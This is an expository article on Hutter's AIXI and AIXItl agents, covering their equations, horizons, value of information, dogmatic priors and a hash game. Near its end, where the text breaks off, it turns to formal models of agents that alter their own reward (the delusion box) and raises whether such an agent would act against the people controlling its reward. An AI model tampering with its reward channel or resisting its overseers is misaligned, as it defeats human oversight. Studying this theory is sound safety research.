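# How AIXI and AIXItl treat their own reward signal

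## AIXI, AIXItl and the reward channel

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a proposal for what artificial intelligence would be with unlimited computation. The agent starts with no knowledge of its world, learns by a universal method of induction, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXItl is a computable version in which Hutter limits the length and running time of the programs the agent may consult. No computer can run AIXI, and Hutter expects a direct implementation of AIXItl to work for toy problems at best. Theorists study them because they can then replace vague questions about very capable reward-maximising agents with questions about an equation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as the best understood formal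 limit of machine intelligence.

Such an agent receives its reward as a number from outside. A designer usually intends that number to indicate something else, such as a clean floor or a won game. Whether the agent treats it that way depends on how the agent's definition uses the number, so the definition comes first, in enough detail to show where reward enters.

### Actions, percepts and rewards

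AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it learns from numerical feedback. It interacts with its environment (everything that is not the agent) in discrete cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment then returns a *percept* $e_k$. The *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far. The agent's next action and the environment's next percept can each depend on any part of the history, however old.

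A percept has two parts, an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. (Some authors use "percept" for only the observation.) The observation can be anything, such as a camera image, while the reward is a single number. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, has in mind the most primitive kind of reward, one bit, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The *reward channel* is the part of the agent's input that carries this number and the physical path by which it arrives. If a trainer presses a button and a cable takes the signal to a robot, the button and the cable are both part of the channel.

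Hutter splits the input to break a formal symmetry between agent and environment. Without the split, both are just machines that pass strings back and forth. He argues that humans will eventually be the environment the agent deals with, and that they want to set the standard for the agent rather than have the agent set it for them.

He also assumes that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, that the agent looks a finite number of cycles ahead, and that rewards lie between zero and some fixed maximum. The ban on negative rewards matters for AIXItl.

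Hutter pictures an agent that exchanges about $2^{16}$ bits per cycle over a lifetime of $2^{32}$ cycles. There are $2^{65536}$ possible exchanges, so the agent will hardly ever meet the same percept twice. It has to generalise from its whole history because it cannot look up what worked last time in a table of familiar situations.

### The universal mixture

An agent that knew the exact program running its environment could simulate every course of action to the end of its life and pick the best one. AIXI does not know the program, so it considers all programs at once.

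AIXI represents each hypothesis about its environment as a program $q$ for a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given the agent's actions, $U$ runs $q$ and prints a sequence of percepts, including rewards. Each program starts with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so every additional bit halves the weight. As the agent receives percepts, any program that would have printed different ones is eliminated, and the rest keep their weights. The weighted sum over all computable environments is the *universal mixture*, written $\xi$, which makes up AIXI's entire belief about the world.

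Ray Solomonoff devised this scheme for predicting sequences that the predictor cannot influence, and Hutter later added actions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu compare the resulting learner to an ideal scientist who keeps every theory that fits the data and considers the simpler ones more probable.

Deterministic programs are enough even if the world is noisy. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give an equivalent form that sums over probabilistic environments $\rho$, each with weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\rho$. They also prove a bound on the prediction error of the mixture $\xi$. The error in each cycle is the squared difference between the probabilities that $\xi$ and the true environment $\mu$ give to the next percept. Summed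 over all cycles, the expected total is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is about 693 over an unlimited number of cycles, so the expected error must approach zero.

The bound covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes. Hutter points out that predicting these percepts well does not guarantee good predictions of what would have followed other actions.

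### The equation, term by term

Veness and colleagues print the definition of AIXI in one line. With $k$ for the present cycle and $m$ for the last cycle that counts, the agent's action is

$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{o_{k+1} r_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\;\big[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

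It reads most easily from the right.

- The last sum takes one complete run of actions and percepts, from cycle 1 to cycle $m$. Everything before cycle $k$ really happened; the rest is one imagined future. The sum adds the weights of all programs that print exactly these percepts in response to exactly these actions. Up to a constant factor, the result is the probability that AIXI gives to that future.
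- The square bracket adds up the rewards in the imagined future.
- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs average over percepts, which the agent does not control, and maximise over actions, which it does. Their order matters. Action $a_{k+1}$ comes after percept $e_k$, so a plan can have branches: go left if the light is red, otherwise go right.
- The $\arg\max$ at the front picks the action that opens the best plan. The agent performs this one action, receives a real percept, and starts the whole calculation afresh.

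Apart from the summation signs, which run over the possible percepts, the reward $r$ appears in two places in the equation. In the condition on $q$, rewards are *data*, and a program counts only if it reproduces every past reward exactly, just as it must reproduce every past observation. In the square bracket, rewards are the *quantity to maximise*. The observation $o$ appears only in the condition on $q$, so an observation can matter to AIXI only through what it implies about rewards. Two futures with the same rewards and the same weight are worth the same to AIXI, whatever it would observe in them.

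A toy case shows both roles at work. The agent has one cycle left and a choice between actions A and B. Three programs have reproduced every observation so far:

| Program | Length | Relative weight | Predicted reward after A | Predicted reward after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 bits | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 10 bits | 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Z | 12 bits | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all three stood, A would score $0 + 2 + 1 = 3$ and B would score $8 + 2.4 + 0 = 10.4$, and the agent would choose B. But suppose that X prints a reward of 0 for cycle 7, where the agent in fact received 1. X drops out, despite its perfect record on observations. A still scores 3, B now scores 2.4, and the agent chooses A. A single past reward, used as evidence, has reversed the decision, and the predicted rewards of the surviving programs have settled it. (Y, the weightier survivor, favours B. The agent chooses A anyway, because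 it averages over its hypotheses instead of betting on the likeliest.)

In one of Hutter's examples, AIXI learns a hidden bit sequence from its rewards alone. The agent must guess the next bit and receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The guess and reward together reveal the true bit, so Hutter leaves the observation empty. For a computable sequence $z$, and an agent that looks only one cycle ahead, the number of wrong guesses is at most of the order of $2^{K(z)}$, because each wrong guess eliminates at least one program. Hutter says the bound is weak, but it is finite. If the observations were rich but the reward were constant, every action would have the same value to the agent.

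The bracket in the equation adds up rewards as numbers, and the equation has no symbol for where a reward came from or what somebody meant by it. The programs $q$ can include hypotheses about such things, and may model trainers, buttons and cables in any detail.

### How far ahead the agent counts

The equation needs a value for $m$, which sets the *horizon*, the number of future steps of reward that the agent counts. Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. For example, an agent might play chess, making one move per cycle and receiving a reward of 1 at the end of each game it wins. With a horizon of one cycle, it would play terribly, because almost no single move earns a reward.

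A fixed lifetime is the simplest option. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) multiply the reward of each cycle by a discount factor $\gamma_k \geq 0$ and require that these factors have a finite sum. A fixed lifetime is the special case in which the factor is 1 up to cycle $m$ and 0 afterwards. Geometric discounting, with factors $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1, is the common textbook choice, but it introduces an arbitrary time scale of $1/(1-\gamma)$ cycles, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent cares about roughly the next hundred cycles. Hutter also considers a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age, and remarks that people aged $k$ years seldom plan more than $k$ years ahead. He prefers the factor $2^{-K(k)}$, whose effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

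An agent that counts all future rewards equally over an infinite lifetime may never collect any. Hutter gives the example of an agent that may take $l$ days of holiday after every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, and earns 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100, which earns 100. Repeatedly working for two days and resting for four would earn only about 73. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work before its holiday. If the lifetime is infinite, the agent always gains by putting the holiday off a little longer, so it never stops working.

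### What AIXI is optimal at

With the horizon in place, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, according to Genewein and colleagues. An agent made for a particular environment may do better there. Hutter also proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. He regards this as a minimum requirement for an optimal agent, not as proof that AIXI is one. He expects a stronger claim to hold, that no program solves or learns problems significantly faster. The weighted average depends on the choice of $U$, since a program that is short on one universal machine may be longer on another. Theorists often treat this difference as irrelevant in the limit, but Genewein and colleagues grant that it may matter in practice.

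Nobody can build AIXI, and Leike and Hutter measured how uncomputable it is. Some uncomputable quantities are at least *limit computable*: a program can print a series of guesses that ends up arbitrarily close to the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has got there. AIXI, as Hutter first defined it with an infinite discounted horizon, is not even limit computable. One reason is that it is hard to find out whether two actions are exactly equally good, even though either would do if they were. The other is how the original value formula handles environments that may stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter obtain a limit computable version by changing the value formula and accepting actions that fall short of the best by some small $\varepsilon$.

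### Building AIXItl

Hutter considers, but does not adopt, the obvious way to get a computable agent, which is to keep only environment programs of at most $l$ bits that run within $t$ steps and plan as before. The agent would still plan by brute-force search through every branch of the tree of actions and percepts, and it would be guaranteed only to match other brute-force planners. This guarantee is weak, because a brute-force chess program with a reasonable time limit plays very poor chess.

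He therefore changed the agent from one that sums over programs for *environments*, as AIXI does, to one that runs through programs for *agents*. In each cycle, AIXItl lets the agent program with the highest rating choose the action. His 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, already contains this idea as a "best vote" algorithm.

The candidates are all programs $p$ that are at most $l$ bits long and compute for at most $t$ steps per cycle. A candidate could be a chess engine, a robot controller or gibberish. It may also store information from one cycle to the next, because a program that had to reprocess its entire history every cycle would be of little practical interest.

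The ideal credential would be the program's true value, the expected total reward under the universal mixture if $p$ took over from here:

$$V_k^{p\xi} = \sum_{q\ \text{consistent with the history}} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,\big(r_k^{pq}+\cdots+r_m^{pq}\big)$$

Here $r_k^{pq}$ is the reward that environment $q$ would output in cycle $k$ if $p$ chose the actions. Hutter omits the normalising factor because only the ranking of programs matters. A program's value is uncomputable, for much the same reasons as AIXI, so Hutter has every program estimate its own. In each cycle, $p$ must output an action and a number $w_k$, its estimate of its future reward.

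A worthless program could then win by printing an enormous $w_k$ every time. To prevent this, Hutter calls $p$ a *valid approximation* if $w_k \leq V_k^{p\xi}$ in every cycle and for every possible history, so its rating of itself can be too low but not too high. AIXItl admits $p$ only if this property has a proof, in some fixed system of formal logic, that is no longer than a third bound, $l_P$.

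Although this value is uncomputable, a computer can approach it from below, which makes it possible to prove a lower bound. The computer runs more and more environment programs for longer and longer, and adds up the weighted rewards that have appeared so far. Rewards were assumed earlier to be non-negative, so later terms cannot lower the total, and a claim based on a partial sum never exceeds the true value. Hutter concludes that, given enough time, there are programs with provable claims that come as close as one likes to the best achievable value.

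His algorithm has nine steps, which come down to these:

1. Generate every bit string of length $l_P$ and read each one as a would-be proof. Keep every program $p$ for which some string proves that $p$ is a valid approximation.
2. Throw out the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If a program prints nothing within $t$ steps in some cycle, stop it and enter a claim of 0 with an arbitrary action.
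4. In each cycle, run all remaining programs on the actual history.
5. Find the program with the highest claim $w_k$ and perform its action.
6. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

For example, if program 1 claims a value of 5.0 and program 2 claims 6.2, both with proofs, and program 3 claims 9.0 without one, step 1 eliminates program 3. Program 2 then acts because it has the highest remaining claim.

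The proofs in this example establish only that program 1 is worth at least 5.0 and program 2 at least 6.2. Program 1 might really be worth 8.0 and understate its value, and program 3 might really be worth its 9.0. AIXItl ranks programs by their justified claims, and a program's true value only sets an upper limit on what it can justifiably claim. The proof for program 2 covers how the program arrives at its figures in all circumstances, not the particular figure 6.2, and AIXItl checks it once, before the first cycle.

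The next cycle has a new vote, which program 1 may win, so each candidate must be able to continue from a position that other programs created. Hutter therefore feeds every program the actions AIXItl took, even when that program would have chosen differently.

Reward plays the same two roles in AIXItl as in AIXI. In the formula for $V_k^{p\xi}$, past rewards help determine which environment programs $q$ are still consistent with the history, and future rewards make up the total that a claim must not exceed. AIXItl never computes the mixture, but every proven claim is about it.

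### The cost, and what Hutter proves

AIXItl's computing time per cycle is of order $t \cdot 2^l$, because there are about $2^l$ candidate programs and each may run for $t$ steps. At $l = 100$ bits, roughly a dozen characters of text, that is about $10^{30}$ programs per cycle. Before the first cycle, AIXItl also searches once through proofs of length up to $l_P$, which takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, or about $10^{307}$ for $l_P = 1000$. Proofs are typically much longer than the programs they are about, so this search takes far longer than everything that follows. The algorithm itself is short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of the three bounds $t$, $l$ and $l_P$.

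Hutter proves an optimality theorem for AIXItl. If a program $p$ is within the bounds $l$ and $t$ and has a proof of validity within the bound $l_P$, then AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than $p$. By Hutter's definition, this means that AIXItl's claimed reward is at least as large as $p$'s in every cycle and for every history. The theorem follows almost immediately from the construction, because AIXItl always adopts the largest claim, and Hutter calls it easy to see. It does not establish that AIXItl collects more reward than $p$ would in any given environment.

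Hutter lists further limits, and the most serious one concerns programs that act well but have no provable estimate of their own expected reward. A brilliant chess program without such an estimate loses the vote to a mediocre program with a respectable one. Hutter doubts that good decisions beyond a certain level of complexity are possible without some process of justification, but he concedes that this justification may not translate, in reasonable time, into a bound on $V_k^{p\xi}$. Some programs never overrate themselves, but either this cannot be proved or every proof is longer than $l_P$. Another limit is that a program may steer the world into a position that only it can handle, and a later vote could then replace it at the wrong moment. A chess player may similarly struggle to finish another player's game.

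Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as the three bounds grow, but he gives no theorem.

### The Cartesian boundary

Hutter formalizes the agent cycle as two Turing machines, the agent and the environment, that share two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor alter. The assumption that agent and environment are separate and exchange only actions and percepts is called the *Cartesian boundary*, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are distinct substances.

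Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can rewrite the player's mind. Similarly, the environment can change what AIXI observes, and therefore what it does next, but it cannot overwrite the policy AIXI uses to choose its actions.

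Each $\max$ over a later action in AIXI's equation assumes that the agent will still be there in that cycle, choosing by the same rule. The programs $q$ take actions as input, and none of them can change how those actions are chosen. Hutter describes a physical robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops working for good. The model can represent this only as an unbroken run of zero rewards, during which the agent keeps issuing actions that have no effect. A real robot would no longer issue actions or be able to learn from the experience. Hutter concludes that an autonomous robot needs some built-in ability to survive before it can begin to learn.

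AIXI also could not discover that the boundary is false. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, AIXI is uncomputable, so it lies outside its own class of computable hypotheses. AIXItl makes the same assumption despite its bounds $t$ and $l$, because its claims refer to the same mixture of external programs.

Removing the boundary between agent and environment can make AIXI worse at predicting its reward. Wyeth and Hutter examined a variant that predicts the entire history, including its own actions, from a single universal distribution, as if the same laws produced both actions and percepts. They considered a very simple environment, where the action is one bit and the reward is a copy of that bit. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this rule, but on some action sequences the variant's predictions never converge to it. Rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities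 sum to one fixes this for deterministic environments. The problematic sequences are adversarial worst cases, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the variant's own policy would ever produce one.

The boundary between agent and environment falls at the last point of the reward channel, where the agent reads $r_k$ from the tape. The trainer, the button and the cable are all part of the environment, so the programs $q$ can model them and the agent's actions can affect them. The delusion box, a device that later authors add to let an agent rewrite its own incoming percepts, is also part of the environment. Reading the number and doing the addition in the square bracket happen on the agent's side, where nothing in the model can interfere with them.

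## How much reward the agent will give up for information

AIXI can seek new evidence as well as learn from past rewards, but sometimes it must give up reward to do so. The *value of information* is the increase in expected total reward that a piece of information makes possible. AIXI gives up at most this much expected reward for the information, so it turns down even perfect information about its reward if getting it means giving up the reward itself. This refusal follows from a short calculation with Hutter's equation, not from a published theorem about AIXI.

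### Where information enters the equation

Hutter also writes the nested sums of the equation as a recursion that handles one cycle at a time. For a history $h$, the highest expected total reward from here on is

$$V(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)\,\big[\,r+V(h\,a\,e)\,\big]$$

Here $\xi(e\mid h,a)$ is the probability that the universal mixture gives to percept $e$ after action $a$, and $V$ is zero after the last cycle. The percept $e$, including its reward $r$, becomes part of the longer history $h\,a\,e$, which the agent uses to plan its next action. AIXI gains from learning only through the second term in the bracket, which is a sum of later rewards.

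Suppose that somebody offers the agent a free and true report before it acts. The agent can choose a different plan $\pi$ for each possible content $i$ of the report, so the report is worth

$$\sum_i P(i)\,\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(h,i)\;-\;\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(h)$$

The amount of reward the agent will give up for a report is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it reads. The amount is zero if the same plan is best whatever the report contains. For example, a cleaning robot built on AIXI would give up no reward for a true report on whether the floor is clean unless the report helped it choose actions that bring more reward, even though its designer may care about the floor itself.

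The value of information also has an upper limit. If no reward exceeds 1 and $n$ steps remain, no plan can earn more than $n$, so no report can be worth more than $n - V(h)$. An agent that already expects 7.7 out of a possible 10 will give up at most 2.3 in reward for any information, even a complete description of its environment.

If AIXI must give up all future reward to get information, the plan has a value of 0, however good the information is, because every reward in the sum is 0. AIXI therefore prefers any plan with a positive expected reward. It would be indifferent only if it expected no reward from any plan, and its definition doesn't specify how to choose between equally good actions.

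### Two levers

Suppose the agent has $n$ steps left and can pull one of two levers at each step. Lever B gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. Lever A gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the agent considers both equally likely, as if two environment programs of the same length fit the evidence so far.

Always pulling B earns $0.6n$, and always pulling A earns $0.5n$ on average. With at least two steps left, the agent does better by trying A once. If A pays 1, it stays with A and earns $n$. If A pays 0, it switches to B and earns $0.6(n-1)$. The average is

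$$\tfrac12 n+\tfrac12\cdot 0.6\,(n-1)=0.8n-0.3$$

Trying A on the first step lowers that step's expected reward by 0.1, from B's 0.6 to A's average of 0.5, but raises the expected reward of every later step from 0.6 to 0.8. Delaying the trial would only leave fewer steps on which to use the result.

A free and true report on A raises the total to $0.8n$, because the agent then pulls the better lever from the start. The report is therefore worth 0.3, the reward lost on a wasted trial (0.6) times the chance of wasting it (one half).

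| Steps left | Best plan without a report | With a free report | Value of the report | If the report uses up a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 0.3 | 79.2 |

With ten steps left, the agent expects a total reward of 7.7 without the report. If reading the report uses up a step in which the agent earns nothing, it expects only 7.2, so it declines. It also declines if reading the report means losing all future reward, since the total is then 0. The information is perfect in both cases. With one step left, the report is worth only 0.2, because the agent would not have risked a trial without it, so the report doesn't save a wasted trial.

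The report's value stays at 0.3 however long the agent runs, because the agent can find out the same thing in one step. If it had to commit to one lever for good at the start, it would choose B and expect a reward of 6.0 over ten steps. The report would then be worth 2.0, and the agent would give up a step for it.

An agent can be willing to give up much more than that for information. Hutter describes a class of environments in which one action out of a huge number gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. With a million equally likely candidates and ten steps, trying one after another earns about 0.00006 on average. An agent in this position would give up nine of its ten steps, but not all ten, to learn which action is right, since one step at full reward is worth far more than ten steps of guessing.

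This assumes that the agent believes the terms of the offer, but the universal mixture always gives some probability to their being false. Suppose the agent with ten steps left gives probability $p$ to the report being free. Accepting is then worth $8p$, which exceeds 7.7 only if $p$ is above about 0.96. An agent that is almost certain the seller is bluffing may therefore accept, but it still does so for the reward it expects to keep.

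### Does exploring mean treating reward as information?

AIXI pulls lever A to see what reward it gives, even though lever B has the higher expected payoff on that step. It therefore treats reward as information about something else, but only as a means to more reward. The agent gives up an expected 0.1 on the first of ten steps and gets back an expected 1.8 over the other nine. With one step left and the same ignorance about A, it pulls B, although pulling A would teach it just as much. An agent that wanted to know about A for its own sake would still have that reason to pull A on the last step.

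A blog post, *emergent exploration*, likewise says that AIXI explores because exploring is the best policy under its beliefs, without any separate exploration goal. Hutter draws a parallel with *bandit problems*, where a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. The traditional Bayesian solution starts with a prior over the odds and maximises the expected sum of rewards. The exact answer uses Gittins indices, which rate each machine by its expected payoff together with what another pull might reveal. Many theorists regard the Bayesian solution as optimal, and Hutter suggests that one may regard AIXI as optimal by construction in the same sense.

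*Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a measure of this reward-directed kind of exploration. Information gain counts everything an agent learns about its environment, whereas exploration potential is, informally, how far the agent expects the values of optimal policies to be from its present estimates. A lever that printed a new fact about a distant star each time it was pulled would offer plenty of information gain, but no exploration potential if the facts had no bearing on reward.

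Some designs score each option by its expected reward plus a separate estimate of the value of information, which is the extra future reward that the knowledge will bring. *Musings on Exploration* describes a variant of the "troll bridge" puzzle in which these designs fail. A troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent's value of information for crossing is above some threshold, and the agent can end up never crossing. AIXI needs no separate estimate, since $V(h\,a\,e)$ already includes the benefit of learning. The puzzle also requires the troll to read the agent's internal scores, which the Cartesian boundary rules out.

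The situation changes if the agent's goal is something other than the number it receives. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the agent does not perceive its reward directly, but can estimate it at any moment by an experiment, which may require a sacrifice. Such an agent can still get reward when it cannot tell how much it is getting. AIXI's reward is the number it receives, so it has no hidden reward to estimate.

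### The dogmatic prior

AIXI compares the reward it would give up for information with the information's value under its own beliefs, and bad beliefs can make that value far too low. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a universal mixture, the *dogmatic prior*, under which AIXI follows a fixed policy and never tries anything else, as long as it expects a little reward from that policy.

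The construction exploits the free choice of universal machine. Take any computable policy $\pi$ and any ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. At the first departure, $\nu$ sends the agent to "hell", where it receives a reward of 0 forever. They then mix the two, for some small $\varepsilon$:

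$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight. But $\nu$ now has a $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ share of the agent's beliefs, about 99% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The share never changes while the agent follows $\pi$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ then give every percept the same probability.

Suppose that $\pi$ is the policy of always pulling lever B, and that B has given a reward of 0.6 for a long time. Leike and Hutter scale values to lie between 0 and 1, like an average reward per step, so staying with B is worth about 0.6. Pulling A is worth 0 if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 otherwise, so at most about 0.01 overall. AIXI therefore pulls B. It faces the same comparison at every later step, so it never discovers that A would have given 1.

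A free report about lever A would not help. Leike and Hutter's theorem covers every history that is consistent with $\pi$ and after which the policy's expected value is still above $\varepsilon$. One such history includes a sign next to lever A with the true statement that A always gives a reward of 1. Under $\nu$, the same sign would appear with the same probability, and pulling A would still lead to hell. The sign is therefore worth almost nothing to this agent, while an agent that believed it would gain 0.4 at every step.

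Leike and Hutter write that Bayesian agents trade off exploring against collecting reward in the Bayes-optimal way, but how much they explore varies greatly with the prior, and they may not explore at all. The agent departs from $\pi$ only when it expects so little reward from $\pi$ that it has almost nothing to lose.

In a sequence prediction task, for instance, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly. Its average reward is then 1/3 per step, less than random guessing would earn. An AIXI that considers only the next reward does succeed at sequence prediction, because the risk of ending up in hell later does not affect its choices.

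Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior* for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. Every program on the altered machine begins with $m$ bits that scramble the agent's first $m$ actions. Averaged over all possible scramblings, the percepts do not depend on the actions, so every policy has the same value and no information is worth giving up reward for.

AIXI's Pareto optimality does not protect it against such priors, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. AIXI has the highest average score only when environments are weighted by its own prior, and a dogmatic AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when they are weighted by the prior of another universal machine.

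How much this matters depends on how strange the required machine is. Leike and Hutter consider both machines unnatural. The indifference prior needs a machine on which every program is longer than $m$ bits. The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss, since its machine can run any program of the ordinary machine with about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ additional bits, which is only 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. One could require short translations between an acceptable machine and some reference machine, in both directions, but then somebody has to choose the reference machine. The theorem proves that AIXI *can* be dogmatic, but not that an AIXI built on an everyday programming language would be.

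A milder form of the problem arises even without an adversarial prior. According to Leike and Hutter, a Bayesian agent that discounts the future does not have time to explore enough, because it has to start collecting reward as soon as possible. They cite Laurent Orseau's proof that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in all computable environments, even in the limit. Bayesian agents do, however, approach the best possible value if they consider only environments in which no mistake is final (formally, ergodic Markov decision processes) and their effective horizon grows without bound.

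The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs justify. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero whichever universal machine it uses. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is worthwhile, because BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can even bring its shortfall to zero by walking into a trap, because every action is optimal once none can earn any reward.

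In Hutter's example of such a danger, the agent's first action leads either to heaven, with a reward of 1 in every cycle, or to hell, with 0 in every cycle. The actions have opposite effects in two possible worlds, so whatever the agent does first leads to hell in one of them. An agent that finds out by trial which world it is in may therefore lose all its reward. In the discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one participant argues that under realistic uncertainty an agent must either forgo knowledge, and potentially good policies with it, or destroy itself.

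### What AIXItl can justify paying

AIXItl takes each action from the program with the highest justified claim about its own future reward. It therefore gives up reward for information only if a program that does so has a higher justified claim than every program that does not.

In the lever example with ten steps left, a program that always pulls B has a true value of 6.0, and its calculation is simple. It might claim 5.9. A program that tries A first has a true value of 7.7, but its claim has to take account of both possible results and of what it would do after each. If it can justify only 5.5 within the time limit $t$, it loses the vote and AIXItl never tries A. (These figures leave out a scale factor that is common to all claims.)

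AIXItl can also give up too much reward for information. A program that spends a step on the report has a true value of 7.2. If it can justify a claim of 7.0 and the program that tries A can justify only 6.5, AIXItl spends the step on the report, though AIXI would not.

Like AIXI, AIXItl refuses an offer that would take away all future reward, provided that some program within its bounds can justify a positive claim for refusing. A program that accepts the offer has a true value of 0, so it cannot validly claim more than 0, and any program with a positive claim beats it. If no program can justify a positive claim, all claims are tied at 0, and AIXItl might accept.

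One kind of information is useful only to the bounded agent, AIXItl. Hutter considers a message encrypted with RSA, a public-key system that anyone could break by finding the two prime factors of a large number. AIXI has unlimited computation and can find the factors itself, so it would give up no reward for them. A program with $t$ steps per cycle cannot factor the number in time, and may earn more overall if it gives up some reward for the factors and decrypts the message. In theory a long enough setup phase would solve the problem for AIXItl, but Hutter concedes that no practical one would.

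### The hash game

Every whole number greater than 1 has prime factors, whether or not a program can find them. The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* presents a game that is not guaranteed to have an answer. The game uses SHA-512, a *hash function*, which turns any input into a string of 512 bits. The hash is easy to compute, but recovering the input from it is practically impossible.

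In each round, the player sees a random-looking 512-bit string $h$ and presses a button, 0 or 1. The player then sees a 256-bit string $s$ whose hash is $h$, whichever button it pressed. Button 1 also pays a dollar. A human would ignore the strings and keep pressing 1.

The post predicts, without proof, that AIXI will do the same most of the time. The shortest description of past rounds is a list of random strings $s$, plus the rule that each $h$ is the hash of its $s$ and that button 1 gives reward. This saves 512 bits per round compared with storing $h$ separately. AIXI has seen the latest $h$ but not its $s$. However, it can search all $2^{256}$ candidates for the right $s$ and see that the latest round fits the same rule.

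AIXItl cannot do this search unless $t$ is astronomically large. At most one in $2^{256}$ of all 512-bit strings is the hash of a 256-bit string, and no program within realistic bounds can tell whether the latest $h$ is one of them. A program's claims must be valid for every possible history, including those in which the latest $h$ is not such a hash. So the program cannot count the models in which the present round is like all the earlier ones, only those in which the earlier strings were hashes and the present one is random.

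Those models treat the present round as an exception, in which the rewards can change as well as the strings. In one such model button 1 still gives the reward, and in another button 0 gives it instead. The second model seems more complicated, but the author points out that it might be shorter in the programming language that defines the prior. If it is, AIXItl presses 0, receives no reward, and learns nothing from this, because the next round brings a new exception. It could miss the reward in every round this way.

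A commenter on *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* objects that the link between $h$ and $s$ is unrelated to the link between button and dollar, so if AIXItl failed here, it would also have to fail if both strings were pure noise. The other participant replies that if a player learned for certain that the latest $h$ was not a valid hash, the game would no longer be the same, and the old strategy might no longer apply. AIXItl treats its failure to prove that $h$ is a valid hash as if it had learned for certain that $h$ is invalid.

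The reply answers the comparison with noise. If the strings were noise, one rule would cover all rounds, including the present one, and AIXItl would have no reason to make an exception. But there is good reason to doubt, as in the objection, that AIXItl would fail in practice. In most programming languages, "the payoffs stay as they were" should be shorter than "the payoffs are now reversed", and AIXItl would then press 1. The example needs an unlucky language, as the dogmatic prior does, but unlike that prior it can make AIXItl fail in a language in which AIXI itself would do well.

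Suppose the game is changed so that the player may pay ten cents to see $s$ before pressing a button. AIXI has no use for the offer, since it can work out $s$ from $h$. Seeing $s$ would solve AIXItl's problem, because one hash computation would confirm that the round is an ordinary one, and a program could then justify a much higher claim for pressing 1. But AIXItl has to decide whether to pay before it sees $s$, when no program can determine whether $h$ is a hash at all, so none can include this benefit in its claim. With an unlucky language, AIXItl would keep its ten cents and go on pressing 0.

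## Formal models of an agent that can alter its reward

AIXI's actions can affect nearly all of its own reward channel. The lever example left this out because neither lever changed a reward on its way to the agent. If some action can change a reward in this way, a few lines of algebra show when AIXI prefers that action. Whether AIXI would also act against the people who control its reward depends on further assumptions, several of which can fail.

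### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described a family of AIXI-like agents that can rewrite their own percepts. They divide the environment into two parts. An inner environment contains the task and issues a percept in each cycle. This percept passes through a *delusion box*, which applies a function $d_t$ to it, and the agent receives only the result:

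$$e_t=d_t\big(e_t^{\text{inner}}\big)$$

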